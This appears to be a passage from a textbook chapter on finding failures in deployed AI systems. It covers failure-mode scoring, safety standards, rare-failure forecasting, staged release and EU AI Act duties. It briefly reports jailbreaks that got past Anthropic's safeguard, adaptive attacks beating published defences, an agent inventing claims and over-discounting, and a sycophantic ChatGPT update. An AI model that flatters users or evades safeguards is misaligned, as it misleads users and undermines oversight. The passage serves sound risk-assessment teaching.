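Detecting questions outside the assistant's range involves a trade-off between missed questions and false alarms. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions a day, of which 50 fall outside its range, and the second program catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the others. Employees receive 45 conversations that need them and 95 that don't, while the assistant answers five questions it should have passed to them. If the shop makes the check less sensitive to reduce the unnecessary work, more bad answers will reach customers. Uber faced a similar choice when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false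 alarms.

The fallback also has to work. An employee who takes over needs to see the earlier conversation and know what the assistant has already promised. An agent that stops halfway through a refund may leave the customer worse off than if it had never started. The Waymo car in Austin sent a question about the school bus to a person, who gave the wrong answer.

Designers can find some of these needs by studying how people do the work now. Winograd describes a Norwegian hospital ward where nurses compared their medicine records every day. This repetitive-looking paperwork prompted short conversations in which nurses resolved inconsistencies or remembered a test somebody had forgotten. A program that automated the comparison could remove those conversations and the corrections they led to. He also advised designers to decide whom a nurse could talk to when a drug order did not fit the standard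 form.

*Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988) described the designer's job as identifying recurring breakdowns and preparing ways to avoid or cope with them. Engineers have a systematic method for this.

### Listing failures in advance

In a *failure mode and effects analysis*, a team lists the ways a system could fail, with the cause and effect of each. The team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. A 10 for detection means nobody is likely to notice the failure before it does harm. Here are three invented rows for the shop's assistant.

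| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a refund policy that does not exist | The shop's documents don't cover the question | The customer buys something they cannot return | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Gives out-of-date opening hours | Nobody updated the web page it reads | The customer makes a wasted trip | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
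| Reveals another customer's address | The customer mistypes an order number and the assistant does not check their identity | A stranger learns where someone lives | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

The first row has a precedent in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misled him about claiming a bereavement discount. The correct policy was on another page of the same website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known to trust that page over the chatbot.

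The team then looks for ways to lower the scores. If a program checked every policy the assistant stated against the shop's documents and blocked any it could not find there, the detection score might fall from 9 to 3, which would make the product 8 × 3 × 3, or 72.

Multiplying the scores can be misleading, because a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. The invented policy and the wrong opening hours tie at 216, although most people would worry more about the policy. The disclosed address has the lowest product despite being the most severe.

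Estimating costs can reverse the ranking. Suppose the invented policy happens once in 5,000 conversations and costs £300 each time, the wrong hours happen once in 50 and cost £2, and the disclosed address happens once in 100,000 and costs £20,000. The average costs per 1,000 conversations are then £60, £40 and £200, so the disclosed address costs the most despite having the lowest product. In 2019, American and German car-industry bodies replaced the product in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that gives most weight to severity.

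A better formula would not help with failures the team never listed. Engineers analysing a brake can go through its parts one by one, but a language model has no part responsible for refunds, so the team has to go through the assistant's tasks and imagine how each could go wrong. The team might well have listed Claudius's excessive discounts, but probably not its claim to be wearing a blue blazer.

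### When nothing has broken

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard mentioned in connection with the Tempe crash, covers harm caused by systems that are working as designed. The cause may be a gap in the specification, a limit of the sensors or software, or foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers change the system's design or restrict its use to deal with known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones to deal with those too. They cannot prove that no unknown hazards remain, so they have to gather enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

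The Tempe crash had examples of both. Jaywalking was a known hazard that Uber's design did not handle, while nobody seems to have recognised the hazard of losing an object's history when its label changed. An update can also move a scenario from one group to another. Stopping for school buses was a safe scenario for Waymo's cars until new software made it hazardous, so developers need to repeat old tests as well as run new ones.

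This approach is harder to apply to a language model because a customer can type anything, whereas roads limit what can happen in front of a car. A shop could still use the four groups to organise its testing and record how each new failure was found.

It can even estimate how much remains unknown. Suppose testers check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from a pilot and find 40 kinds of failure, 12 of which occurred only once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after two British mathematicians, uses the number of kinds seen once:

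chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure ≈ 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

At 50,000 conversations a day, that is about 60 new failures on the first day. The estimate works only if later customers resemble those in the pilot and testers recognise the failures they see. It does not measure how serious the new failures will be.

### Searching for failures nobody listed

Simulation lets developers run thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous or rare to test in the real world. The vending simulation showed, without risk to a real business, that a late delivery could make an agent's behavior break down for a long time. But a simulation contains only what its builders put into it. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors. A simulated customer may be more patient or less inventive than a real one.

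In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make the system fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a safeguard at Anthropic that resembles the shop's second program. The safeguard checks what users write and what the model answers, and blocks dangerous information such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method that reliably gets past the safeguard on most forbidden questions.

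That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. But when Anthropic let the public attack it, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Because the two versions differed, the public test does not contradict the first result, but it shows why developers have to test the version they plan to release.

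A low failure rate in adversarial testing may reflect weak attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. Adversarial testing can also neglect ordinary customers, who are more likely to confuse an assistant by accident. Rabanser and colleagues' tests with reworded instructions address that problem more directly.

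Some failures are too rare to turn up in any test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from smaller tests. They measured each query's probability of producing a particular unwanted behaviour, however small. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added queries, so they could extend the trend to much larger numbers. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But the developer has to choose the behaviour before measuring it, so the method does not discover kinds of failure that the developer hasn't thought of.

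A *staged release* exposes the system to real customers a few at a time. Suppose a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 conversations, and the shop gives the assistant 1 per cent of its 50,000 daily conversations. In two weeks the assistant will handle 7,000, with about a 50 per cent chance of at least one failure. A full release would average five failures a day. The smaller release limits the harm and makes the assistant easier to withdraw, but it helps only if somebody notices the failure.

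In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. The trial had included real users, but it measured whether they were pleased, and flattery could improve that result.

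### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these methods compulsory for *high-risk* systems. These include software for sorting job applications, software for judging people's creditworthiness, and safety components of certain regulated products. An ordinary AI shop assistant would not normally be high-risk. The Act places most of the duties on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It calls an organisation that uses the system a *deployer*.

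| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand |
| 13, stated limits | Give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks |
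| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, make the system as resilient as possible to errors, and protect it against attacks, including adversarial examples where relevant |

Article 15 also lists backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness. Article 14 requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness may not be enough, because people are poor at monitoring systems that rarely fail.

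These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well they work in practice.

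### Stating limits that nobody has mapped

Article 13 requires providers to describe a system's limits. No provider can list every input that a language model will get wrong, and the article allows for this by covering only known and foreseeable circumstances. A provider could therefore comply and still leave out the failures that would surprise users most.

A provider can always state the limits it has chosen, such as restricting a recruitment program to applications in English for office jobs. Stating these limits doesn't show that the program works well everywhere within them. Uber's car was within every limit the company had set when it hit Elaine Herzberg.

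A provider that cannot predict which cases its program will get wrong can still report how it tested the program. Instructions for the recruitment program could include its error rate for each type of job, how many applications the provider tested, which kinds of application it left out, and an estimate of how often new kinds of failure still appear. An employer could use this information to decide how many of the program's decisions to check.

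That would be less useful to the person overseeing the program under Article 14, who has to decide whether to trust a particular result. Unless the provider can describe a pattern in the errors, the overseer must check every application or accept some errors. The provider can still reduce the number of errors or limit the harm each does, for example by letting the program recommend candidates for interview but never reject anyone.
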